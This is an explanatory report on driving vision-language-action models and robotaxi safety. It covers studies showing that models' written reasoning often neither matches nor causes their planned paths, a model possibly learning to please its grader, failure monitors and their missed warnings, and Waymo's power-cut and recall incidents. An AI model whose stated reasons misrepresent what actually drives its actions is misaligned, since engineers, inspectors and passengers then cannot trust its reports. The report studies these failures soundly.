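| Model | Scenes with all stated actions carried out | Score of planned path | Score of stated actions |
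|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 28.6% | 3.13 | 3.90 |
| OneVL | 39.1% | 3.91 | 4.42 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 15.9% | 4.69 | 4.30 |
| Alpamayo 2 | 14.0% | 5.06 | 4.69 |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 50.3% | 3.65 | 4.01 |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 43.5% | 4.40 | 4.55 |
| Molmo2-ER | 2.7% | 2.15 | 3.49 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38.9% | 4.05 | 4.10 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 33.4% | 4.18 | 4.31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.7% | 3.57 | 3.89 |

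Even the most coherent model failed to carry out at least one of its four stated actions in about half of the scenes. Alpamayo 2, the best planner, carried out all four in only 14%. This figure overstates the mismatch, because one wrong action fails the whole scene. Alpamayo 2 carried out 56% of its individual actions, and if each had an independent 56% chance of matching, all four would match in about 10% of scenes. Still, an engineer who trusted its traces would be wrong about nearly half of the actions.

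Errors in reading the text probably explain little of this mismatch. The classifier identified reworded actions correctly about 95% of the time, and the mismatch persisted when the general-purpose models wrote in Spanish or Chinese.

When a model's stated action and its path disagreed, the stated action was usually better. Excluding ties, it was better in 86% of disagreements for AutoVLA and 85% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Wagner and colleagues describe most of these models as "a good planner trapped behind a bad decoder". The two Alpamayo models are exceptions, with stated actions that were better in only 46% and 38% of disagreements.

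The comparison may favour the text, because Wagner and colleagues used 500 scenes from their own dataset to tune the model that turns stated actions into paths, but did not prepare the driving models this way. Some of the improvement may therefore come from that tuning. The gain for GPT-5.6 Luna was also only 0.05 points.

They suggest that these results make reasoning traces more trustworthy for auditing than people have assumed. That doesn't follow for passengers or safety inspectors, because they need to know what the car will do, and a better plan doesn't help them if the car doesn't carry it out.

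### Why a readable reason may not be the cause

Wagner and colleagues tested in two ways whether a model's reasoning trace produces its driving path. If it does, hiding or corrupting the trace should make the path worse. When they hid the trace from the part of Alpamayo 2 that produces the path, the model's score improved slightly, from 5.06 to 5.10. Alpamayo 1.5 and AutoVLA also improved slightly, while OneVL got slightly worse. The researchers then made the two Alpamayo models write with so much randomness that the text became nonsense, but the quality of the paths fell much less than the coherence of the text.

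Alpamayo 2's lead over the standard end-to-end models therefore can't depend on the text it writes while driving. Learning to write that text may have improved the rest of the network, or the lead may come from general knowledge or more driving data.

The design of these models makes this possible. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that Alpamayo's action expert draws on everything the vision-language model has processed, including the camera images and the car's past motion as well as the text. There are two routes from scene to path:

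scene → text → path

scene → path

If a pedestrian steps out, the text may mention the pedestrian and the car may brake, even if the second route alone caused the braking. The text and the braking would then be correlated without the text causing the braking, like the dashboard light and braking in de Haan and colleagues' example. In OneVL, the text can't be the cause, because a separate component writes it from internal numbers that already determine the path. Like a saliency map, a trace can look convincing without showing what controlled the car.

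Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, changed the text more precisely. They rewrote a model's decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right", and measured how far the path moved, subtracting the effect of a paraphrase with the same meaning because any change of wording can shift the path a little. The largest effect they found was in Alpamayo 1.5, where the rewritten decision moved the end of the path by about 2.1 metres, enough to matter in traffic. The effect was 19% of that of blanking out the cameras, which is a drastic change.

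In AutoVLA and ORION, deleting the text or replacing it with filler generally had a larger effect than changing its meaning. These models seem to depend on having some text, whatever it contains.

Manalu and colleagues also compared the stated direction with the unedited path. Alpamayo 1.5's path ended on the stated side in only 71 of 155 scenes, about the rate expected by chance, while AutoVLA's did so in 187 of 202 scenes from another dataset. Some of Alpamayo's mismatches may come from the shape of the road, because a gentle bend can move a car sideways more than a nudge within its lane.

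Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber found a much stronger effect in *VLADriveBench* (2026). They put Alpamayo 1.5 on an empty road in the CARLA simulator and replaced its reasoning with text about a car ahead. After 5.9 seconds, the model had travelled 20.1 metres less than it otherwise would have. Text that called for acceleration made it plan to go slightly faster. The meaning of the text clearly affected this model's driving in this setting.

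ORION gave the opposite result. One of its own traces made it slow down, but the same words in random order slowed it just as much, and repeating the word "depicts" slowed it almost twice as much. Yet ORION's stated intentions agreed with its driving more often than Alpamayo 1.5's did, so agreement between text and action is not evidence that the text causes the action.

The difference between the Alpamayo results probably comes from the images. Alpamayo learned from real roads, and Nguyen and colleagues think CARLA's simulated images weakened its use of vision, which would give the text more influence. If they are right, reasoning has the most influence when a scene looks unfamiliar, which is also when it is most needed. But the text may also be least reliable then. On a suburban route in CARLA, Alpamayo 1.5 got stuck in all four trials while its reasoning traces described speed bumps and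 animals that weren't there. When the researchers replaced the text with an instruction to accelerate, it finished the route every time.

### Training the reasons and the path to agree

NVIDIA's researchers tried to reduce this mismatch through training. In *Alpamayo-R1*, one of the rewards is 1 if the behaviour the model describes matches its path in both steering and speed, and 0 otherwise. Rewarding only the quality of the reasoning lowered the match from 0.62 to 0.53, even though the explanations improved. Adding the consistency reward raised the match to 0.85 and also made the paths more accurate.

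Those figures were calculated with the same rule that was used to give rewards in training. Alpamayo 1.5 was trained with reinforcement learning to make its planned path match its stated actions, but Wagner and colleagues found that the path included all the stated actions in only 16% of scenes. Although they used a stricter measure and harder scenes, the improvement didn't carry over in full.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, went further by checking the intermediate steps. Their critic, a network called Pinocchio, checks five links:

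- whether the description fits the scene
- whether the justification follows from the description
- whether the decision follows from the justification
- whether the path carries out the decision
- whether the path also fits the justification

They used its verdicts as rewards while training on American scenes, then tested the resulting model on about 20,000 scenes in Germany. All five links held in 61.4% of scenes, compared with 43.4% for a version rewarded only for accurate paths and 57.5% for one whose reasoning was graded against an expert's, a method similar to NVIDIA's. The model's average path error was 4.32 metres, slightly larger than the 4.17 metres with the path-only reward.

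To see whether this helps with rare hazards, Foutter and colleagues used Google's Gemini to add fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. Their model's text and path were both appropriate in five scenes (7.6%), compared with three (4.6%) for Alpamayo 1.5. They describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is only two scenes. All the models failed in more than 90% of cases, though the artificial images may have contributed to that. Gemini also labelled the critic's training data and graded the answers, so their model may partly have learned to produce answers that Gemini grades well.

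Even perfect agreement between a network's stated reasons and its planned path would not prove that the reasons determine the path. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a network can work out the path in some other way and write text to match. Training for agreement rewards the network equally for changing either the path or the text to fit the other.

Wagner and colleagues' method of converting stated actions directly into a path avoids this problem because the car then has no other source of instructions. However, simple commands can't express every detail of a manoeuvre. When they reduced the expert driver's paths to such commands, the result scored only 5.93 out of 10. Alpamayo 2 also did worse with this method than when it planned freely.

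This method guarantees that the stated action causes the path, but not that the stated reason caused the action. A model might write "slow down for the cyclist" when brake lights further ahead led it to slow down. To find out, testers have to remove the cyclist from the camera images and run the model again. Manalu and colleagues did this with three models, using software to erase objects the models had cited in their reasoning. The new reasoning traces no longer mentioned the erased objects, but the new paths did not always match the new traces. Even an unreliable trace can therefore help testers choose which object to remove.

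## Recognising an unfamiliar situation and falling back safely

Neither general knowledge nor a written reason guarantees that a car will respond correctly to a strange scene. Developers can reply that the car doesn't have to understand the scene. A driver who meets thick smoke on a country road slows down without knowing what is burning, and a car could do the same if it detected something unusual and acted cautiously. Engineers would then only need to plan for unfamiliar situations in general, rather than anticipate each one. For this to work, the detector has to respond when the driving network is about to make a mistake, and some cautious action has to be safe at that moment.

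### Confidence, disagreement and distance

The cheapest detector uses the network's own confidence. A network that labels objects gives each class i a raw score zᵢ, then converts the scores into shares that add up to 1:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

If the largest share is below a threshold, such as 70%, the software treats the object as unfamiliar. However, the shares only compare the classes on the engineers' list with each other. In an invented example, a car in plain view scores 6 for "vehicle", 1 for "pedestrian" and 0 for "bicycle", which gives "vehicle" a share of 99%. A mattress scores 2, −3 and −4, each 4 lower than the car's score, but the share for "vehicle" is still 99%.

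Energy-based detectors use the total, Σⱼ e^(zⱼ), instead of each class's share of it. The total is about 407 for the car and 7 for the mattress, so this detector would flag the mattress. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a study of vision-based aircraft landing, cites the method alongside several others.

Developers can also compare the answers of several networks trained on the same recordings, with the same design but different random starting numbers. The training data pushes the networks towards the same answer in familiar scenes, but their answers can differ in unfamiliar ones, just as the two braking-distance formulas nearly matched at the recorded speeds but not at 70 mph.

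*Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) describes a lidar detector of this type. Each network draws boxes around the objects it detects, and the system merges boxes for the same object if at least three networks drew one. It then rejects any merged box whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold lets fewer wrong boxes through but rejects more correct ones.

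In an early driving example, Filos and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, used disagreement to choose the path itself. They trained networks by imitation in one simulated town, then tested them on hills, roundabouts, busy streets and abnormal turns. Each network k scored a candidate path y by how likely an expert would be to drive it. One version of their planner chose the path with the best average score. A more cautious version judged each path by its lowest score:

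chosen path = arg max_y min_k score_k(y)

Suppose three networks score driving straight on at 9, 8 and 1 out of 10, and slowing down at 5, 6 and 5. Driving on has the higher average, 6 against 5.3, but slowing down has the higher minimum, 5 against 1. If the car chooses by the minimum, one network's low score can rule out a path without anyone having to identify the hazard.

A detector can also measure how far a scene is from the training data. Engineers run the training images through the network and store the features from one internal layer. For each new image, the software finds the distance to, say, the tenth-nearest stored example, and raises an alarm if that distance is larger than it is for 99% of ordinary scenes. Bonnasse-Gahot's finding that classifiers do better on images close to a training example supports this approach. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) mentions a related method,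 in which a network learns to compress and redraw ordinary images. If it redraws a new image badly, the image is probably unusual.

All of these detectors can work with data from a single moment. A car can also compare its earlier forecasts with what other road users then did. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) treats an unfamiliar situation as starting when the forecast errors begin to follow a different pattern. One unusual error could be chance, so the software has to wait for more. Settings that reduce false alarms often delay real ones.

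### Why a network can be confidently wrong

Training rewards a network for giving the right answers high scores in recorded scenes, but usually doesn't penalise high scores in other scenes. A network that has learned to recognise an open road by its lane markings and converging edges will find both in a photograph of a road printed on a wall, so its confidence may be high. Other networks trained on the same data have probably learned the same cues, so they will agree. The photograph's features may also be close to those of real roads. A camera-based detector could therefore miss the wall that every model in Fail2Drive failed to handle, whether it relies on confidence, agreement between networks or feature distance.

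Shortcuts learned in training cause the same problem. If a developer trained ten networks on recordings that showed the dashboard brake light, all ten might learn to brake only when the light was on, and their agreement would look like certainty.

Unfamiliarity is also an imperfect sign of danger. A detector that measures how unusual a scene looks could flag a pedestrian carrying a disco ball, who needs no special response, but miss the construction worker with a loose stop sign, who looks much like part of an ordinary street scene.

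### How well recent monitors work

Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *SRP*, trained a monitor to predict failure instead of unfamiliarity. They ran three driving networks on the 220 Bench2Drive routes and recorded collisions, missed red lights and stop signs, and departures from the route. The monitor, a form of linear probe, learned to recognise the internal values the networks produced in the two seconds before a failure. It combines its scores so that many harmless objects don't hide one alarming one.

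With false alarms in just under 5% of ordinary frames, it gave these results on routes it had not trained on:

| Driving network | Failures with a warning | Average warning, counting misses as zero |
|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 49.7% | 0.70 seconds |
| UniAD | 72.5% | 1.12 seconds |
| VAD | 71.3% | 1.23 seconds |

The warnings that did come were therefore about 1.4 to 1.7 seconds ahead on average. A car at 30 mph covers 19 to 23 metres in that time. With half a second of delay and hard braking, it needs about 22 metres to stop, so many of the warnings would be barely early enough.

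These figures somewhat overstate the monitor's performance, because Liang and colleagues chose the alarm threshold using the test routes. When they set it beforehand using other routes, the monitor warned of only 43.7% of DriveTransformer's failures, while a simpler one that tracks changes in the car's recent plans and controls warned of 60.1%. A false-alarm rate of 5% also amounts to three seconds of false alarms in every minute of driving. And because the monitor learned from recorded failures, its results are little evidence of how well it would detect types of failure that nobody has recorded.

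Results for robots that handle objects look much better. *OGAM* (2026) reports a monitor that detected 87% to 100% of failures and wrongly stopped 3% to 5% of successful attempts. It checks whether the robot's network is attending to the right object, and in most of the failures it didn't detect, the robot attended to the right object but physically missed it. The median stop came 5 to 12 seconds into an attempt. A robot arm can usually wait that long and then pause with little harm, but the delay is too long for a car approaching a mattress.

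### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate detector will produce mostly false alarms if the scenes it looks for are rare. The following figures are invented. One frame in 100,000 is truly unfamiliar, and the detector catches 95% of those frames while raising a false alarm on 1% of the rest. Ten million frames, or about 278 hours of driving at ten frames a second, would give:

| | Frames | Alarms |
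|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 100 | 95 |
| Ordinary | 9,999,900 | 99,999 |

The share of alarms that are real is

95 / (95 + 99,999) ≈ 0.00095

or about one in a thousand. The car would have a false alarm every ten seconds on average. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.001%.

Developers can reduce false alarms by requiring several alarms in a row. But false alarms in successive frames aren't independent, because a shadow that confuses the detector in one frame is still there a tenth of a second later. Three in a row therefore occur more often than the one in a million ordinary frames expected if each frame had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm. Each extra frame also uses up time the car may need for braking.

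### Slowing, stopping and pulling over

How many false alarms a developer can accept depends on how the car responds to them. Slowing from 30 to 20 mph more than halves the braking distance, and an unnecessary slowdown usually delays the trip only a little. If the car braked hard at every alarm, the false ones would cause phantom braking.

When slowing isn't enough, a car can stop, but stopping is safe only in some places. A car that stops in a freeway lane becomes an obstacle itself. Stopping on a railway crossing, in rising water or beside a burning vehicle leaves the passengers in danger, and stopping on a narrow street can block an ambulance. *AutoAgent0*, the supervisor that chooses recovery manoeuvres for a driving network, prevented many collisions on Fail2Drive, but in some of those cases the car stopped and stayed there because the supervisor found no acceptable way to continue.

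When a self-driving system can't continue, it should reach a safe stopped state, which the industry calls the minimal risk condition. This often means pulling over. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, says that if an Aurora truck requested help and nobody answered, it would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. But pulling over requires more driving, and in 2023 a Cruise car dragged a woman while doing so.

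Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, wants the industry's definition to include a minimum standard. His *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* discusses a car that pauses in an active lane in a way a human driver would not. He writes that such a car arguably belongs at level 3 of the standard automation scale, where the system may rely on a person as its fallback, rather than level 4, where it must reach a minimal risk condition by itself.

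A company can also avoid some dangerous stops by keeping its cars off certain roads, as Waymo did when it suspended freeway rides in November 2026.

### Asking a person

Remote assistance lets a car request help from someone who can interpret the scene. In a letter to US senator Edward Markey in February 2026, Waymo's head of operations, Ryan McNamara, described how this works at Waymo:

1. The software sends a request when it meets an ambiguous situation, sometimes even if it could confidently go on without help.
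2. The system passes the request to an available agent with the right training.
3. The agent answers a question or suggests a path, usually within seconds of the request.
4. The software checks the advice against current conditions, and follows or rejects it.
5. The agent returns to a general pool and takes the next request, from any car.

Waymo's agents do not watch particular cars or steer them. Waymo has a tool that lets a specialist prompt a car stopped beside the shoulder of a fast road to move over at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 had used it only in training. Tesla gives its staff more control. As a last resort, they can take over a stationary robotaxi and drive it remotely at up to 10 mph, according to Tesla's letter to Markey.

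Remote assistance reduces the harm from false alarms, since an unnecessary request takes only a few seconds of an agent's time. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That can be enough if cars need help at different times, but a shared cause, such as a power cut, can make hundreds of them need it at once.

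### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The main outage began at 1:09 pm and peaked about two hours later at about 130,000 customers, according to Smart Cities Dive. Traffic lights went dark across the city, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that mobile networks failed too.

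Waymo's engineers had already programmed its cars to treat a junction with a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns to cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. At some of them, though, the software also requested a remote agent's confirmation that it was safe to go, and the car waited for an answer. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and says they had worked during smaller outages.

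Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area. For the first few hours they crossed dark junctions without notable trouble. At about 3 pm Waymo started returning cars to its depot because of power cuts at its own facilities. At about 5 pm confirmation requests rose far above normal. Agents took longer to answer, and some cars waited at junctions, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 pm Waymo suspended its service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back.

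The cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. Waymo says not all of these were at dark signals, and that some resulted from ordinary traffic or other people's erratic driving. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the remaining cases, which numbered at least 63 according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority.

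Stopped Waymo cars have blocked or delayed emergency vehicles and public transport in San Francisco. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance that set out at 5:14 pm and met a disabled Waymo car on the way. Staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo car fully blocked a street that a fire crew needed to reach a burning building. A third held up a public transport vehicle for 41 minutes. Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times, with one call lasting 53 minutes, and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, most of it on hold.

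The surge in requests does not explain every obstruction. Firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 pm, more than two hours before the surge began, had to move a Waymo car out of the way. SFMTA also cautions that its staff had more urgent work than recording robotaxis, and that the effects of stranded cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

### Why the plan for one junction failed for the fleet

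A pool of agents can quickly fall behind. In an invented example, 70 agents who take 30 seconds over each request can answer 140 a minute. If 800 cars each meet a dark junction every two minutes and request confirmation every time, they send 400 a minute. The queue grows until most of the cars are waiting, and each car then gets an answer about once every 5.7 minutes. The waiting cars block junctions and slow everyone else, including the crews sent to retrieve them.

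Smith suggests that other faults may have made the delays worse. If mobile networks failed, some cars may have had no contact with an agent. The cars may have rejected the advice they received, or Waymo's system for sorting and assigning requests may have worked poorly under the overload. He also notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so agents may have needed to free them in a particular order, which is difficult in a system that handles each car separately.

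Waymo called the outage "a unique challenge", but Koopman called the failure "entirely foreseeable" and told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The evidence mostly supports him. Waymo had written a rule for dark junctions, and the cars could follow it. The company also knew that power cuts darken many junctions at once, but it had not adapted its confirmation checks to a large fleet in a large outage. Its planners failed to anticipate the problem when setting staff levels and procedures, so more driving data would not have fixed it.

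The power cut also shows a limit to caution as a general response. It was reasonable for any one car to wait for confirmation, but when hundreds of cars did so, they delayed an ambulance.

### What Waymo changed

By the end of January 2026, Waymo had added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. Waymo could also mark a region as blacked out so that cars there would send fewer requests. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, quotes Waymo's Chinmay Jain telling a city hearing in March that cars in a marked region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights. The company also increased training for its hotline staff and added a system for prioritising problems.

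At the same hearing, supervisor Bilal Mahmood contrasted the hotline wait of about 50 minutes with the 30 seconds he said the law requires. The Voice of San Francisco reports that he urged Waymo to expand its staff and be able to draw on many more people in an emergency.

The changes to the cars should help in another power cut, but they rely on Waymo recognising the shared cause. Other single events have also disabled several cars at once, possibly without a shortage of remote agents. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked San Francisco traffic over the holiday. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Waymo paused its service in the city in November after a storm left several cars stuck on flooded streets, causing traffic jams.

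### What companies disclosed about remote staff

Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo's representative, citing trade secrets, refused to say at a hearing on January 9, 2026, how many cars had stalled in the power cut. The company published the count three weeks after the hearing.

Markey then asked seven developers of self-driving vehicles about their remote staff. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, criticises Waymo as the only one of the seven to use agents abroad, and notes that those agents need a local driving licence but not an American one. It also objects to the longer signal delay, typically 250 milliseconds one way compared with 150 for agents in the United States. The extra tenth of a second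 would matter for remote steering but matters much less for advice, and it would have made no difference in the power cut, when cars waited minutes for an answer.

The report's doubts about the quality of the advice are more serious. All seven companies said their vehicles would reject dangerous instructions, but the NTSB found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended after an agent gave the car incorrect information. The software's check did not prevent the mistake, so asking a person for help can also introduce errors.

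None of the seven companies would say how often its vehicles receive help. Waymo told Markey that the rate per mile had fallen and that its cars resolve the "vast majority" of their requests before an agent answers. If so, most requests came from cars that turned out not to need a person. The undisclosed rates would be the closest public measure of how often the software is uncertain, although they would omit cases in which it was wrong with high confidence.

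## What robotaxis have done in unusual situations on public roads

Robotaxi companies don't publish how often their cars request help, but some of the cars' mistakes become public because a US manufacturer that finds a safety defect has to report it to NHTSA, which publishes the report. Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo filed at least five recalls over how its cars responded to particular situations.

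| Situation | Reported to NHTSA | Vehicles | Known events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped school buses | December 2025 | 3,067 | 12 citations, no collisions |
| Flooded road | May 2026 | 3,791 | One car |
| Freeway construction zones | June 2026 | 3,871 | 13 entries in April and May |
| Closed freeway lanes | November 2026 | 4,488 | 11 entries in October and November |
| Police directing traffic by hand | November 2026 | 4,488 | One collision |

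None of these cars had to visit a garage, because Waymo owns the fleet and so can install new software or restrict where the cars drive. The vehicle counts include every car with the affected software, even if it did nothing wrong.

Reports differ on the November vehicle count. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives 4,488 vehicles for each recall. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871, which is the June figure and was probably carried over by mistake.

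### Stopped school buses

American driving manuals tell drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and to stay stopped until the signals end. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station aired video of a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. NHTSA says the car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and down the side with the extended stop arm.

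Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software has features that keep its cars from holding up priority vehicles, including buses. On August 20, 2025, Waymo released a version that predicted other road users' intentions in a new way. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a car yielding to a school bus was in the bus's way, and the car drove on to clear the path.

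The car had recognised the bus and made the right decision, then replaced that decision with a wrong one. A lack of school buses in the training data probably wasn't the cause, because Waymo says the behaviour appeared only with the August release. According to Waymo, a change in one part of the software triggered an old feature in the wrong place. This gives little support, at least for these first incidents, to Koopman's guess that end-to-end learning made the behaviour hard to train away.

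Waymo's monitoring detected the first known school bus incident on September 22. Engineers identified the cause in October, and Waymo had corrected every affected car by November 17. Waymo links 12 citations to the fault. School districts counted more violations, 19 in Austin and six in Atlanta, according to Reuters reporting summarised in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The Robot Report notes that five of the Austin violations came after Waymo had assured the district that updates would solve the problem.

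The violations continued after the correction. One, on January 12, 2026, was the case in which a remote agent gave a car the wrong answer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs it from video. The empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three human drivers then passed the bus. The car sent a request that read, "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth human driver passed, an agent in Michigan answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus, followed by a fifth human driver.

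This time the software was uncertain about the signals and the person failed to recognise them. The recall had not addressed that problem. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus had human drivers, which suggests that the offence is common, although observations from one street on one morning aren't enough to estimate a rate. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often people pass school buses illegally, but the report doesn't include those figures.

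On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA counted happened after Waymo said it had finished the correction. This doesn't prove that the correction failed, because the period after it was much longer. The faulty version was in wide use for about two months of the school year, and roughly nine school months had passed since. If the correction had cut violations from a hypothetical 30 a month to 10, there would still be 60 before it and 90 after it. A growing fleet would increase the later count further. NHTSA has kept the real total confidential, so outsiders cannot properly calculate how the rate changed. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

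### A flooded road

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed".

The software had detected the water and registered that it might be too deep, so someone at Waymo had anticipated floods. The company had also shown off simulated floodwater two months earlier. The error was the decision to keep going, which is hard to reconcile with Raichelgauz's complaint after the recall that manufacturers train cars by feeding them examples.

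It is less clear why this was wrong, because the report's entry for the cause is blank. Waymo describes the defect as slowing but not stopping on "higher speed roadways". The software may have needed stronger evidence before stopping on a fast road, where another vehicle may hit a stationary car from behind. Or it may have underestimated the depth, which would make this partly a failure of recognition. The word "potentially" is consistent with either explanation.

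Human drivers also misjudge floodwater. According to the US National Weather Service, more than half of flood-related drownings happen when someone drives into dangerous water. We can't use that figure to compare how often Waymo's cars and human drivers enter floods, because nobody counts the drivers who turn around.

Waymo responded the same day by narrowing the operational design domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) confirms that on May 11 the company was still developing a permanent remedy. This kind of restriction helps only if someone can predict where it will flood, and in November a storm left several Waymo cars stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco.

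The flood case also gives critics some support. The recall covers software going back to March 2022, so the weakness may have existed for four years before one car's encounter with a flooded road exposed it. The software had a category for dangerous water, but someone also had to find out how the car would respond to it at 40 mph.

### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo's cars have had more trouble with construction zones than with floods. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo lists six cases in Phoenix, one on April 11, 2026, and five on April 19, in which its cars did not recognise signs closing a ramp and drove past them into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted its freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned of closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones closing off a lane and into an active construction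 zone.

The Phoenix cases were failures of recognition. For the Bay Area cases, Waymo says the software wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. A car with the first fault might detect the cones but cross the line anyway, for example to avoid a truck, while a car with the second would not recognise that the cones marked a construction zone. The report doesn't give the number of cars with each fault, and perhaps Waymo couldn't tell.

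To address both problems, Waymo improved how its cars recognize construction zones, prioritized the zones over other hazards, and made the cars slow down when they might be in one. It also made more remote assistance available to cars that entered one. Freeway driving resumed on June 25.

The problem then returned, with eight more incidents between October 1 and November 6, according to the new recall report quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Waymo issued an update on November 6 to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days later, three cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones.

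Those three cars were on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo car on Highway 280 tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting November 11, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety", but did not announce the ban until November 17 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then paused freeway driving everywhere. It had been using freeways in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Before returning to California's freeways, Waymo has to show that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complicated conditions.

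Roadworks are foreseeable, and Waymo's cars had driven on California freeways for years before the company offered public rides there, so its recordings must contain many traffic cones. The statistical reading could still explain part of the failure, because crews lay out each site slightly differently and some layouts may be very different from anything in the training data. Waymo's software might also use a shortcut, like the Fail2Drive models that relied on a single cue at construction sites. The recall report doesn't describe the layouts or the training data, so there is no way to check either possibility.

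The incidents also came in clusters, with all 13 of the April and May entries falling on three dates. Every car in the fleet runs much the same software, so if one car mishandles a layout, the next probably will too. This makes the number of distinct failures smaller than the number of entries, so engineers have fewer problems to fix, but a road crew may have seven cars come through the cones in a day.

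Human drivers also injure and kill people in construction zones, with about 900 deaths a year in US work zone crashes, according to federal figures. Those include deaths from rear-end crashes in the queue before the site and from collisions unrelated to the roadworks, so the total doesn't show how often people drive past cones into a closed lane. Without that rate and the number of freeway miles Waymo's cars drove, it's unclear from the 24 entries whether the cars are worse than people.

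### A traffic break and an officer's hands

The Waymo car on Highway 280 had encountered a traffic break, in which police cars with their lights on weave slowly across all the lanes to slow the traffic behind them, so that someone can remove debris from the clear road ahead. The Waymo tried to overtake the police cars, briefly driving onto the shoulder, before the officers blocked it.

Of these cases, this one comes closest to the critics' picture of a car that lacks common sense. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, remembers his first traffic break, soon after he moved to California. He had no idea what it was, but he saw police cars swerving with their lights on, guessed that the police didn't want anyone to pass, and stayed behind them. Marcus's driver at the parade does much the same thing.

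The situation was new to Hogan, but Waymo should have known about it, because traffic breaks are routine on Californian freeways and an engineer could have looked them up. The accounts of the incident describe only what the car did, so it is hard to say which part of the software failed. The car might have classed the police cars as slow traffic, or it might have recognised them as police and found a gap that its rules allowed it to use.

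The last recall concerns the situation that worried Brooks in 2017, a police officer directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo car followed an officer's directions at an intersection, something then briefly blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. Waymo finished updating the cars on November 6, almost two weeks before it filed the recall.

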